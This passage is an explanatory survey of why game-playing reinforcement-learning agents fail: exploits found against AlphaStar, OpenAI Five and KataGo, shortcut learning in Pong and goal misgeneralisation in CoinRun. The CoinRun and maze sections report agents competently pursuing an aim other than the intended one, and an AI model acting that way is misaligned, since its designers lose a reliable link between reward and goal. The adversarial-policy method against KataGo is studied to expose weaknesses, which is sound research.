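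That last point holds whether or not the network can reason about causes. A small repertoire is also weaker evidence of rigidity than it seems, because AlphaStar was free to choose its own strategy on the ladder, and an agent that wins most of its games with one plan gains little by varying it. The trapped units are stronger evidence, since no opponent forced that mistake. But people picked out these games because something odd happened, so the reports don't show how often it did. The suspected accounts were winning 90% to 95% of their games early on, so most opponents could not take advantage of such lapses.

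### Ten wins in a row

OpenAI gave the public a better chance to look for weaknesses during Arena, a four-day event in April 2019. People knew they were playing OpenAI Five, could try again as often as they liked, and traded ideas on Reddit and Discord. OpenAI Five won 7,215 games and lost 42.

Berner and colleagues report that opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as wins, some of them right after the draft. Without these, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0% instead of 99.4%. Excluding them raises the defeat rate from about six to ten per thousand games.

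GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the bot first lost after 459 games, to Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. Most teams that won once struggled to win again, but one team won ten games in a row. A team with a 24% chance of winning each game, the average for teams that won at least once, would win ten in a row less than once in a million attempts, so this team had almost certainly found a real weakness in the bot.

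Dota 2's map has three lanes, along which small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base. According to ONE Esports, the team used split-pushing, which means attacking along one lane while avoiding a battle with the enemy's heroes. It also killed OpenAI Five's creeps before they could get near its base. This protected the team's buildings while its own attack continued, because buildings are much harder to destroy when none of the attacker's creeps are nearby. The team's players used invisibility to escape or to attack buildings unnoticed. Once they had exposed the Ancient, the structure that decides the game, OpenAI Five was slow to defend it, and they destroyed it quickly with items bought for damaging buildings.

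This plan avoided large group battles, which were what the agent did best. Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five relied heavily on them. At one stage of its training, all five heroes tended to stay together in a single lane, so the team began assigning them to random lanes and penalising them for leaving. In self-play, both sides share such preferences, so an opponent that refuses to fight is probably rare. The training did include random changes to starting conditions, items and heroes, but these are not the same as facing an opponent with a different plan.

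Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-written programs. The ten wins don't contradict this, because split-pushing against OpenAI Five took skill and coordination. In a post quoted by ONE Esports, Brockman acknowledged that the scripted parts of the system were a weakness that more training would not fix, but said the agent could still learn to handle invisibility. The scripted parts included the courier and the order in which heroes bought items. Some of the agent's rigidity therefore came from its programmers' scripts, not from its training distribution.

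### Losing to an easier opponent

Even a weak opponent can expose a gap in an agent's training. Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*, using a game with a known perfect strategy.

An attacker has pieces on levels numbered 0 to *K* and tries to get one of them to level *K*. On each turn, the attacker divides the pieces into two groups. The defender destroys one group, and the pieces in the other move up a level. The defender wins by destroying all the pieces.

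A piece on level *l* has to survive *K* − *l* more turns to reach the top. If the defender chose at random, the piece would survive each turn with probability 1/2, so its chance of reaching the top would be 1/2 multiplied by itself *K* − *l* times. Adding up these chances for all the pieces gives the potential of the position:

φ = Σ n(l) × 2^−(K − l)

where n(l) is the number of pieces on level *l*. If φ is below 1, the defender can always win by destroying the group with the higher potential. The surviving group then has at most half of the total. Moving up a level doubles its potential, which brings it back to no more than the previous total. A piece at the top has a potential of 1 by itself, so no piece ever gets there.

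Suppose *K* is 3, with one piece on level 2 and three on level 0. The first piece has a potential of 1/2 and the others 1/8 each, which makes 7/8 in total. If the attacker separates the advanced piece from the other three, the defender has to destroy the advanced piece. The remaining three then move to level 1 and have a combined potential of 3/4. If the defender destroys the three instead, the advanced piece reaches the top and the attacker wins.

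Raghu and colleagues trained defenders against the best possible attacker, which makes the two groups as equal in potential as it can. The games started with a potential of 0.95, so the defender could always win. The researchers then tested the defenders against an attacker that puts only 10% to 40% of the potential in one group. This attacker is easier to beat in theory, because the defender can remove more than half of the potential each turn, but the defenders did significantly worse against it.

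The likely reason is that the best attacker divides the potential roughly evenly, so training against it rarely penalizes a defender for choosing the wrong group. If the attacker divides a potential of 0.95 evenly, each group has 0.475. Whichever group the defender destroys, the other moves up and its potential doubles to 0.95, so the defender can still win. With a 10–90 division, the groups have potentials of 0.095 and 0.855. If the defender destroys the smaller one, the other's potential doubles to 1.71, and the defender can no longer force a win. Some of the agents had not learned to compare the groups even in the simplest case, and chose to destroy a group that was empty.

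This is an unusually clear example of brittleness because the game has a known solution, so the new opponent was provably no harder. Raghu and colleagues used small networks and a simple game, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about larger systems. They partly fixed the problem by training the defender against an attacker that was learning at the same time. The defender then did noticeably better against the lopsided attacker, although it had never met that attacker in training. An opponent that is still learning probably divides the pieces in many ways, good and bad.

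### League training, step by step

AlphaStar's league applies the same remedy on a much larger scale. In games like StarCraft II, strategy A may beat B and B may beat C, but C beats A. In ordinary self-play, an agent that only learns to beat its latest version can cycle through these strategies indefinitely. It can avoid this by playing all its past versions equally often, but then it spends much of its training on opponents it already beats almost every time.

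The league starts with twelve agents, each a copy of a network trained to imitate human players of its race. Three are main agents, one per race, which eventually play people. Three are main exploiters, trained only to beat the current main agents. The other six are league exploiters, which look for strategies that beat the entire league.

As the agents train, the system regularly saves frozen copies of them, which stay in the league as opponents. Vinyals and colleagues report that this produced almost 900 players. A main exploiter joins the league once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or when its time runs out. It then restarts from the original imitation network, which encourages it to find a different weakness. League exploiters have a 25% chance of the same reset each time they add a copy, and main agents never reset.

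A main agent plays 35% of its games against current main agents, 50% against past players of every type, and 15% against past main exploiters and old main agents that it can no longer beat. If there are no opponents of this last kind, it plays that 15% against current main agents instead.

For the games against past players, a formula determines how strongly the system favours difficult opponents. If *x* is the agent's win rate against an opponent, that opponent's weight is

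f(x) = (1 − x)^p

and its share of the games is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A higher *p* concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. With three opponents and *p* = 2, the shares are as follows.

| Agent's win rate | Weight | Share of games |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.5% |
| 80% | 0.20² = 0.04 | 7.5% |
| 30% | 0.70² = 0.49 | 92.0% |

Equal sampling would have given the hardest opponent only a third of the games. The shares change as the agent improves, and once it wins 80% of its games against the third opponent too, the second and third get about 48% each. The agent therefore can't raise its average by doing well against easy opponents and neglecting one that beats it. This pushes the agent to improve its worst result, so it can't easily ignore a rare but effective strategy once an exploiter has found it.

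DeepMind tested parts of the design in smaller experiments with Protoss agents. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. In another comparison, agents that trained only by self-play had a weakness that their rating didn't reflect. They were rated almost as highly as agents that also played past opponents, but their lowest win rate against any of their own earlier versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the others.

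### What the league leaves out

DeepMind tested the league against outside opponents by training a separate set of agents to follow 17 strategies its researchers had hand-picked. These included early flying units and the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds defensive cannons near the enemy's base at the start of the game. The main agents never trained against these opponents, but did increasingly well against them as league training went on.

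The 17 strategies were less foreign to the league than this suggests. DeepMind described each one using statistics such as the order in which a player constructs buildings, the same kind it took from human games to guide the main agents. During training, the main agents were sometimes rewarded for following strategies sampled from those games, so they may have faced cannon rushes from other agents many times. The test shows that the league prepared them for new opponents with recognisably human plans, but it is weaker evidence about plans absent from the human data.

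The ladder results are limited in a different way, because they do not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar through repeated play, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge. For the final games, DeepMind spread AlphaStar over several accounts to make it harder to recognise, so most opponents had no opportunity to study it and come back with a better plan. Arena did allow repeated play, which makes it a better test of exploitability, even though its opponents were weaker on average than the world champions.

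Another way to look for weaknesses is to freeze the finished agent and train a new opponent solely to beat it, as researchers later did with Go programs. During AlphaStar's training, the main exploiters were the opponents trained to beat the main agents. They became less successful over time, which suggests that the main agents had fewer weaknesses left. But each exploiter had limited training time and began by imitating people, so it could have missed weaknesses. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes a later StarCraft II agent, notes that after a reset, AlphaStar's exploiters could become competitive with the main agent within a single training period, even though the main agent had been learning since the start.

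League training's three types of agent also add greatly to the computation, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Nine of AlphaStar's twelve agents existed only to improve the other three. When the TStarBot-X team tried to give its exploiters as many training steps as DeepMind had, a single training period took more than ten days.

Pokémon is a more recent test of related methods. In its official tournament format, each player assembles a team of six creatures and brings four to a battle, with two on the field at once. Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) estimate in *VGC-Bench* that about 10^139 teams are possible. They trained some agents by self-play and others against pools of earlier versions. One of the pool methods uses a game-theoretic calculation to choose opponents. Several agents began by imitating human players.

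With one fixed team for both training and testing, the researchers' methods beat a professional player. When the researchers increased the number of teams, performance fell, even for the method that had been best with one. Part of the difficulty is that the number of match-ups grows with the square of the number of teams. Ten teams produce 100 match-ups and a hundred teams produce 10,000, so with the same total training, the agent gets a hundredth of the practice in each. It can make up for this only if what it learns in one match-up also helps in others, but in Pokémon a good move with one team may be a mistake with another.

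## Small changes to a familiar game

New heroes and opponents give an agent something to learn, but many agents also fail after changes that require no new skill, such as a different picture for the player's character or an opponent that moves less.

Much of the evidence comes from games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Researchers usually train an agent on one game, with the screen as its input and the score as its reward, and then report how well it plays that same game. The game varies so little during training that the agent can rely on anything that stays the same.

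### Making Atari games easier

*HackAtari* (2024) introduced software of the same name that changes an Atari game by altering values in the console's memory while the game runs. For example, it can stop the traffic in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a motorway. Blüml and colleagues used it to simplify games that agents already played well, then tested the agents on the simpler versions without further training.

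The agents' scores fell sharply on many of these versions. Agents that could cross a busy road had trouble when the cars stood still. In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, they missed the ball when the opponent became easier to beat. The researchers tested several standard algorithms, so a flaw in one of them probably doesn't explain the drop. Only agents trained with IMPALA, a method that collects experience from many copies of a game at once, were a partial exception.

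People coped much better with the same changes. They read the rules and the goal before they played, whereas the agents had to work out both from the score. On many of the original games, people scored far below the agents, so the study compares how much each side's score changed rather than who played better. If an agent drops from 1,000 points to 400 while a person goes from 200 to 220, the agent is still ahead, but only the agent has lost a skill it seemed to have. The paper's title, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, is a much broader claim than that people adapt better to small changes.

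In *JAXtari* (October 2026), Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues confirmed the result with a wider range of changes. They rewrote Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly, and trained agents on 15 of them with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. The agents scored lower on most of the modified games, including simplified ones, and rarely scored higher. In several games, swapping only the pictures of the objects was enough to lower scores.

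A drop in score doesn't always mean an agent has failed, though, because the paper warns that a change can alter a game's goal or its best strategy. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to her captive joey, but agents earn more by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. One HackAtari variant removes the monkeys, which makes the climb safer but takes away the agents' main source of points. Their scores would fall even if they played the new version sensibly.

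### Following the wrong paddle

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right action in training for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. The best-documented case is in Pong, where each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found it in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) by training an agent whose decisions people can read. The agent receives a list of objects and the distances between them, then chooses an action by following a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions.

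In one position, the tree chose its move by comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's code makes the computer opponent always follow the ball's height with a small delay, and the correlation between the height of the opponent's paddle and that of the ball is above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide.

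Suppose the ball leaves the opponent's paddle at height 100 and will reach the agent's side at height 40. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball down to about 40. An agent that stays level with this paddle also moves to about 40 and returns the ball. An agent that watches the ball does the same, so both agents earn the same reward.

In a HackAtari variant called LazyEnemy, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. This should make the game easier, because the opponent is often out of position when the ball comes back. But the agent's shortcut is to copy the opponent's paddle, which now stays still as the ball approaches the agent. If both paddles are at 100, the agent stays there and the ball passes 60 units below.

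The researchers also made the opponent invisible while it kept playing normally. Both the readable agents and ordinary neural networks, which see only the screen, then played about as badly as an agent that acts at random. The decision tree shows only the readable agent's rule, but the networks' similarly poor play suggests that they had learned a similar rule. A common way of inspecting networks is to highlight the parts of the screen that influence a decision. This would not have revealed the rule, because it had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible.

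The researchers fixed the fault by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agent. The new agent could play both ordinary Pong and the version with an invisible opponent, so the old agents hadn't failed for lack of necessary information. But the fix depended on someone first discovering the shortcut and knowing that the agent didn't need the opponent's position.

### Why an easier version is better evidence

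As with the microRTS map, a second agent trained on the changed game can separate brittleness from difficulty. Call the first agent's score on the original game A and its score on the variant B, and let C be the second agent's score on the variant. The drop then has two parts:

A − B = (A − C) + (C − B)

The first part measures how much harder the variant is, and the second measures how much the original agent loses because it didn't train on the variant. If the variant is easier and points are equally available, C is at least as high as A. The first part is then zero or negative, so the second is at least as large as the drop in the agent's score. If the variant is harder, we can't tell much about the second part from the drop alone without measuring C.

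*Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) tested agents on alternative modes of Atari games. Atari's designers had built these modes decades earlier for people's entertainment, so the changes were not picked to make the agents fail. Each agent trained for 50 million frames with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the future reward of every possible action.

In one mode of Freeway, some cars speed up and slow down, but the game looks the same. The agent scored 31.4 on the original game and 15.8 on this mode, while an agent trained on the mode scored 29.9. The mode's difficulty therefore accounts for only 1.5 points of the 15.6-point drop. In Hero, a game about rescuing miners from caves, the agent's score fell from 9,034 to 82 when it had to start at level 5. Most of that drop came from the harder start, since an agent trained from level 5 scored only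 1,425.

Another Freeway mode has more and faster vehicles, including buses. The original agent scored 0.2 there, and an agent trained on that mode scored 4.8. Repeating the best single action throughout the game, regardless of traffic, scores 5.0, which is higher than either agent.

At first, practice on ordinary Freeway also improved the agent's score in this busier mode. With further training, that score fell again while the agent kept refining its play on the ordinary game. Training rewards only play on the ordinary game, as the formula for J implies.

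### How much regularisation helps

Regularisation methods discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Farebrother and colleagues combined dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend on a few of them, with L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. The table compares scores on the changed games.

| Variant | Trained on original | Original, with regularisation | Trained on variant |
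|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, more and faster vehicles | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Freeway, cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 |
| Hero, start at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 31.0 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 456 | 754 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 179 | 290 | 518 |

Regularisation helped in most of these variants and hurt in Breakout. It usually closed less than half of the gap with an agent trained on the variant. The Space Invaders results are averages over training runs that differed widely. The gains were most consistent in Freeway, but the researchers had used Freeway to choose the strength of both methods, so its results may overstate the benefit.

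Regularisation helped more when the agents could keep learning. Farebrother and colleagues trained each agent for another 50 million frames on the new variant. In Hero, agents first trained with regularisation reached 4,105 points, against 497 for those trained without it. In the busier version of Freeway, both did well, scoring 25.4 and 22.5 respectively. The ordinary network had therefore learned something useful about Freeway, even though it scored almost nothing when the traffic first changed. A score measured immediately after a change can understate what an agent has learned.

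### Giving the agent objects instead of pixels

An agent that sees only pixels has to learn that a group of pixels is a car or a ball. If a program first identifies the objects, a new colour or position should affect the agent less.

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The system learns local rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when a ball touches a brick. It chooses its actions by picking a reward it could reach soon and working backwards to the moves that would produce it. Because the rules describe neighbouring objects, they still hold if the paddle is moved up the screen.

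Schema Networks scored 41.4 on a version of Breakout with the paddle a few pixels higher, slightly more than its 36.3 on the standard game. A3C, a popular algorithm that learns a policy directly, scored 0.6 on the same version. With a wall in the middle of the screen, Schema Networks scored 35.2 and A3C scored 9.6.

A3C's low scores are weaker evidence of brittleness than they seem. The paper gives no score for A3C on standard Breakout, so we can't tell how far its performance dropped, and the algorithm had trained on only 200,000 frames. Kansky and colleagues also tested a version of A3C with information about objects added to the image, and comparing the two versions is more informative. The locations of objects were of little use to A3C without rules for how the objects behave. Adding the information changed its average score from 0.6 to 11.1 with the raised paddle, though with a very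 wide spread, and from 9.6 to 8.0 with the wall.

How a program presents the objects also matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) compared several formats for presenting them in Amidar, a game in which the player fills in a grid while avoiding enemies. The researchers then changed the appearance of either the enemies or the player.

| What the agent sees | Original | New enemy | New player |
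|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screen | 565 | 555 | 150 |
| Objects without the background | 491 | 352 | 323 |
| Identical blocks for all objects | 520 | 531 | 541 |
| Blocks shaded by type of object | 449 | 526 | 439 |
| A separate layer for each type | 526 | 108 | 527 |

Object-based input protects an agent only against changes that the input format removes. An agent that saw the ordinary screen lost 73% of its score when the player was given a new picture. Agents that saw every object as the same plain block lost nothing, because the new pictures did not change their input. But an agent that saw each type of object in its own layer was very sensitive to a new enemy, probably because the enemy appeared in a layer that had been empty during training.

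It also doesn't protect against changes to the rules of play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* found that its agents remained vulnerable to these changes. Object-based agents in the HackAtari study adapted better than those that saw pixels, but still lost points on some simplified games. The readable Pong agent is the clearest example, because it received the ball's exact position but still followed the opponent's paddle.

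Data augmentation, which trains an agent on altered copies of the screen, such as shifted or recoloured images, has a similar limit. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse and colleagues describe such methods as broadly useful for robustness but point out that they don't show which assumptions an agent has learned. An agent trained with many colours has less reason to depend on any one of them, but the opponent's paddle still follows the ball in every recoloured copy of Pong, so the shortcut works as well as before.

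### Running past the coin

The Pong agent could no longer return the ball. Other agents keep their skill after a change but use it for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, the platform game with generated levels. The coin had always been at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places that the agent could reach, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

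The paper distinguishes two ways of missing the coin. If the agent dies or gets stuck on the way, this is a capability failure. If it reaches the end without the coin, this is goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent competently pursues an aim that matched the intended one only in training. Training on thousands of different levels had taught the agent to run and jump well, but in every level "move right" and "get the coin" had led to the same place.

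Once the agent reaches the end of the level, it may have nothing left to do. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, describes an agent that kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain sight behind it. This agent, which had trained on 100,000 levels, collected the coin in 59% of the test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava, not because it was trying to reach the coin.

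Researchers disagree somewhat about whether such agents ignore the coin completely. The 2021 paper measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. Agents missed the visible coin less often than that rate would predict, so seeing it seems to have influenced them somewhat. But Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, examined a CoinRun agent's internal state and found signs that it did not represent the coin at all. The agents in the two studies may have differed, and a weak influence could be hard to detect inside a network. Either way, the coin affected the agents' behavior far less than its role in the game would suggest.

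Trinh and Nguyen also let the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved its results. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had already gone wrong. If a network doesn't register the coin, it can't use the coin's unusual position to detect that something has changed.

Changing the training levels works better. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin at random points in the rightmost fifth of each level. Agents trained this way could collect coins anywhere in the level. The coin had moved only a little, but an agent that just ran to the end could now miss it and lose the reward. Like the fix in Pong, this required the researchers to know which two things the agent might confuse.

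Goal misgeneralisation differs from a badly chosen reward, although the results can look alike. In CoinRun, the agent is rewarded for reaching the coin but learns to pursue a different goal. Kangaroo gives more reward for punching monkeys than for reaching the joey, so an agent that stays at the bottom of the level has learned the behaviour that was rewarded. Training on more varied levels would not correct this. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the joey, and their interpretable agent then completed the level every time.

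### Whether the tests are fair

These agents fail when the game changes because their training never required them to generalise. They learned to score points in one fixed game, and an agent that never meets a motionless car there gets no reward for knowing how to walk past one. Farebrother and colleagues observe that researchers often train and test an agent on exactly the same task.

It is a weaker defence of what people concluded from the scores. Blüml and colleagues point to the 2015 paper that made DQN famous, which described its agent's task as using past experience to handle new situations. Readers could reasonably take a high score as evidence that the agent understood the game, but the score alone can't support that conclusion, because a Pong agent can earn it by copying its opponent.

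People and the DQN agents each had an advantage in this comparison. People knew the goal in advance and had a lifetime of experience with roads and balls. The agents had trained on 50 million frames, or more than nine days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. It is therefore hard to blame their failure to cross a slightly different road on too little practice, though all of that practice was of one kind.

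The objection is strongest where training leaves the aim open. In another test from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a mouse in a maze learned to reach a yellow line. When it was then offered a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went for the gem. This is a mistake only if the designers cared about the shape and not the colour, and the agent had no way to learn from its training which one mattered. But the moved coin still gives the same reward as before, and so does every point in Pong, so the agents in those tests fail by the measure they were trained on.

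## Positions that a strong program wrongly judges as won

A Go program can lose badly even when the board, rules and scoring are unchanged, if its opponent steers the game into a type of position that self-play rarely produced. KataGo has lost thousands of test games this way, usually after predicting for most of the game that it would almost certainly win.

### How an estimate becomes confident and wrong

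Let *v* be KataGo's value estimate for a position in a self-play game, from 0 to 1, and let *z* be the game's result, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[z ln v + (1 − z) ln(1 − v)]

If the program estimates a player's chance of winning at 0.5, the training penalty is 0.69 whoever wins. If it estimates 0.99, the penalty is only 0.01 when the player wins but 4.6 when the player loses. A confident mistake therefore adds a large penalty during training, but only as often as the mistake occurs.

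Suppose the network can't distinguish a rare kind of lost position from a common kind of won position, and that 999 out of every 1,000 positions in the combined group are wins. Estimating a win probability of 0.999 for all of them gives the lowest average training loss. This estimate is accurate on average, but it will be wrong every time against an opponent who can bring about the rare kind in every game. Learning to tell the two kinds apart perfectly would reduce the average training loss on these positions by only about 0.008, so training provides only a weak signal for learning the difference.

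Self-play may also reinforce a wrong estimate. Both sides use the same network, so if it rates a doomed group of stones as safe, the side that could capture the group may never try. The group then survives, its owner wins, and the result appears to confirm the estimate.

### One cycle of the search

Monte Carlo tree search gives a program a chance to discover such a mistake before it moves. The search repeats one cycle many times, and Go researchers count each repetition as a visit. In each cycle, the program follows the most promising move, then the most promising reply, and so on until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It adds this position to the tree, and the network gives a value estimate for it and the policy's probabilities for the next move. The program then averages the new value into the record of every move that led to the position.

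Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, describe how Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program of the same general design, selects its path. At each step it takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average of the *n* values found so far below that move:

Q = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

U is a bonus for moves that the policy favours and the search has rarely tried. In AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose design Leela and KataGo follow, it is

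U = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the position before it, and c is a constant. As *n* grows, U shrinks and the choice depends more on Q. On the opponent's turns, the program reverses the values, since a good result for one side is bad for the other. When the search ends, the program normally plays the move with the most visits.

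Averaging works well when the network's errors point in different directions, because an overestimate in one position offsets an underestimate in another. It can't remove an error that all the positions share. Suppose a program examines 1,000 continuations that all contain the same doomed group. In 990 of them the group is still on the board, and the network scores each at 0.98. Only ten reach the capture, and these score 0. The average is

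(990 × 0.98 + 10 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.970

so the move still looks almost certain to win. The search can recover from this, because it now knows a reply that refutes the move and will choose that reply more often. But even if every later continuation scored 0, it would take another 941 visits to bring the average below 0.5. A program that stops at 1,000 visits has already moved by then.

Haque and colleagues recorded a mild case in an endgame where White has a pawn one step from promotion and Black has a rook. Two king moves win and a third draws. Leela's network gave the drawing move the highest policy probability and the highest value. That move kept the highest average value for 6,000 visits, and the program switched to a winning move only after about 12,000.

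Some errors persist through much longer searches. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle with a forced checkmate that Leela did not find after examining 60 million positions. Of those positions, 92.5% followed a different move, which the policy had rated about twice as likely to be best, and only 7.4% followed the move that starts the mate. The mating line includes a sacrifice by the side that already has fewer pieces, so it looks bad until the search reaches the checkmate.

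### Capture, life and rings in Go

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, is safe. The opponent would have to fill both to capture it, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. Players call such a group alive, and call a group dead if its owner can't save it.

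A cyclic group is a closed ring of connected stones around other stones. In the attack on KataGo, the opponent builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it. The opponent then surrounds KataGo's ring. Unless the ring has two eyes, it can survive only by connecting to safe stones or by capturing some of the stones around or inside it. KataGo has many chances to do this but plays elsewhere while the opponent fills the ring's liberties. The ring is usually so large that losing it decides the game.

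### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* found this weakness by training an adversary program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it was not trained to imitate KataGo. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random settings and played early, weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones.

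The first adversary exploited the scoring rules for computer Go by getting KataGo to pass too early. The game then ended while KataGo's large territory still contained a few enemy stones, so that territory did not count. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a hand-written rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They trained a new adversary against this version, and it learned to capture rings.

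The table shows its results against the original program, without the passing rule. The adversary itself used only 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move. At 10 million positions, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary's win rate falls as KataGo searches more, although the figure at 10 million comes from only 50 games and could easily be off by 12 points in either direction. But the adversary still wins most of its games at that setting, so more search can't be relied on to fix the weakness it exploits.

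Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but its games against people show that it had not simply become a stronger player. *Human games*, a page of game records from the same project, reports that Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, beat the ring-capturing adversary in both of their games, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points. The adversary was at a disadvantage in these games because it predicted his moves as if he were KataGo. The team doubted that a better model of him would have changed the results, since the adversary also did poorly against some older versions of KataGo.

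### When KataGo's estimate changes

In a typical lost game, KataGo's value estimate stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often just one move before the opponent captures the ring. The position may have been lost long before then. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's summary, describes KataGo as confident of winning "even many moves after it has irreversibly lost". The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less confident.

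*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* also compared KataGo's predictions with the final results across many games. In games that the adversary won, the cross-entropy loss of these predictions stayed well above its level in self-play until about 40 or 50 moves before the end. The capture therefore tends to come well before the game is over, and KataGo's estimate becomes accurate too late to help it.

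The late change is to be expected, because the search averages the scores of many continuations. While the capture is far away, nearly every continuation ends with the ring still standing, and the network scores these positions as wins. Once the capture is a few moves away, many continuations reach it and the average falls. Attackers can exploit this by giving their own surrounding stones plenty of liberties. According to *Positional adversarial training*, which annotates some of the later games, this may force KataGo to look further ahead to see the danger while it can still escape.

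### Other programs and human attackers

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player who loses to novices should win practically none. The wins also came from capturing rings. David Wu, KataGo's developer, tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on selected positions and found that all of them badly misjudged rings. In the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, he suggests that the win rates were low mostly because the adversary had practiced only against KataGo and these programs played different moves.

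People can adjust to a new opponent more easily. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. *Human games* reports that he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. He also won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot, the strongest then available on the KGS Go server. In the other game he captured the ring but still lost on points. He even beat this bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, and a top human player with that advantage would almost never lose.

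A person can describe the plan in a few sentences and carry it out against different programs, so the weakness is not limited to one network. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

### Why the network misjudges rings

Wu's explanation starts with KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points, so a fact about one side of a group needs many layers to reach the other. A simple way to count a group's liberties would be to keep a running total at each stone. The network would take the total from the stone to the east, add any liberties of the current stone, and pass the sum west. It would do the same in the other directions.

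This gives the right total if the group is a line or has branches, because each message eventually reaches an end, but on a ring a message can keep going around. If a ring of 20 stones has five liberties, the count is correct after a message has gone around once, but rises to ten if it goes around again. To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it has already counted, which is harder to learn. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they appear in almost every game and a few layers can take in the whole shape.

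The best evidence that the ring matters comes from Wu's edited positions. When he broke the ring but kept the inner stones surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. It made no difference whether most of the liberties were inside or outside the ring. This shows that the network's error depends on the closed shape, but not that the network counts liberties twice. Wu called double counting a hypothesis and was more than 70% confident in the general account.

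*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* compared KataGo's internal signals in two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The signals were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26. A later version of KataGo, trained against the attack, differed from the original in much the same channels. These channels therefore seem to be related to rings, although the comparison doesn't show what they calculate.

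Wu also attributes the problem to rarity. He estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the network has little to gain from learning a more complicated method of counting. After KataGo's developers began starting a few tenths of a percent of self-play training games from positions with rings, its estimates for many such positions changed dramatically within two months. This supports the view that the network was able to learn these positions but had lacked practice.

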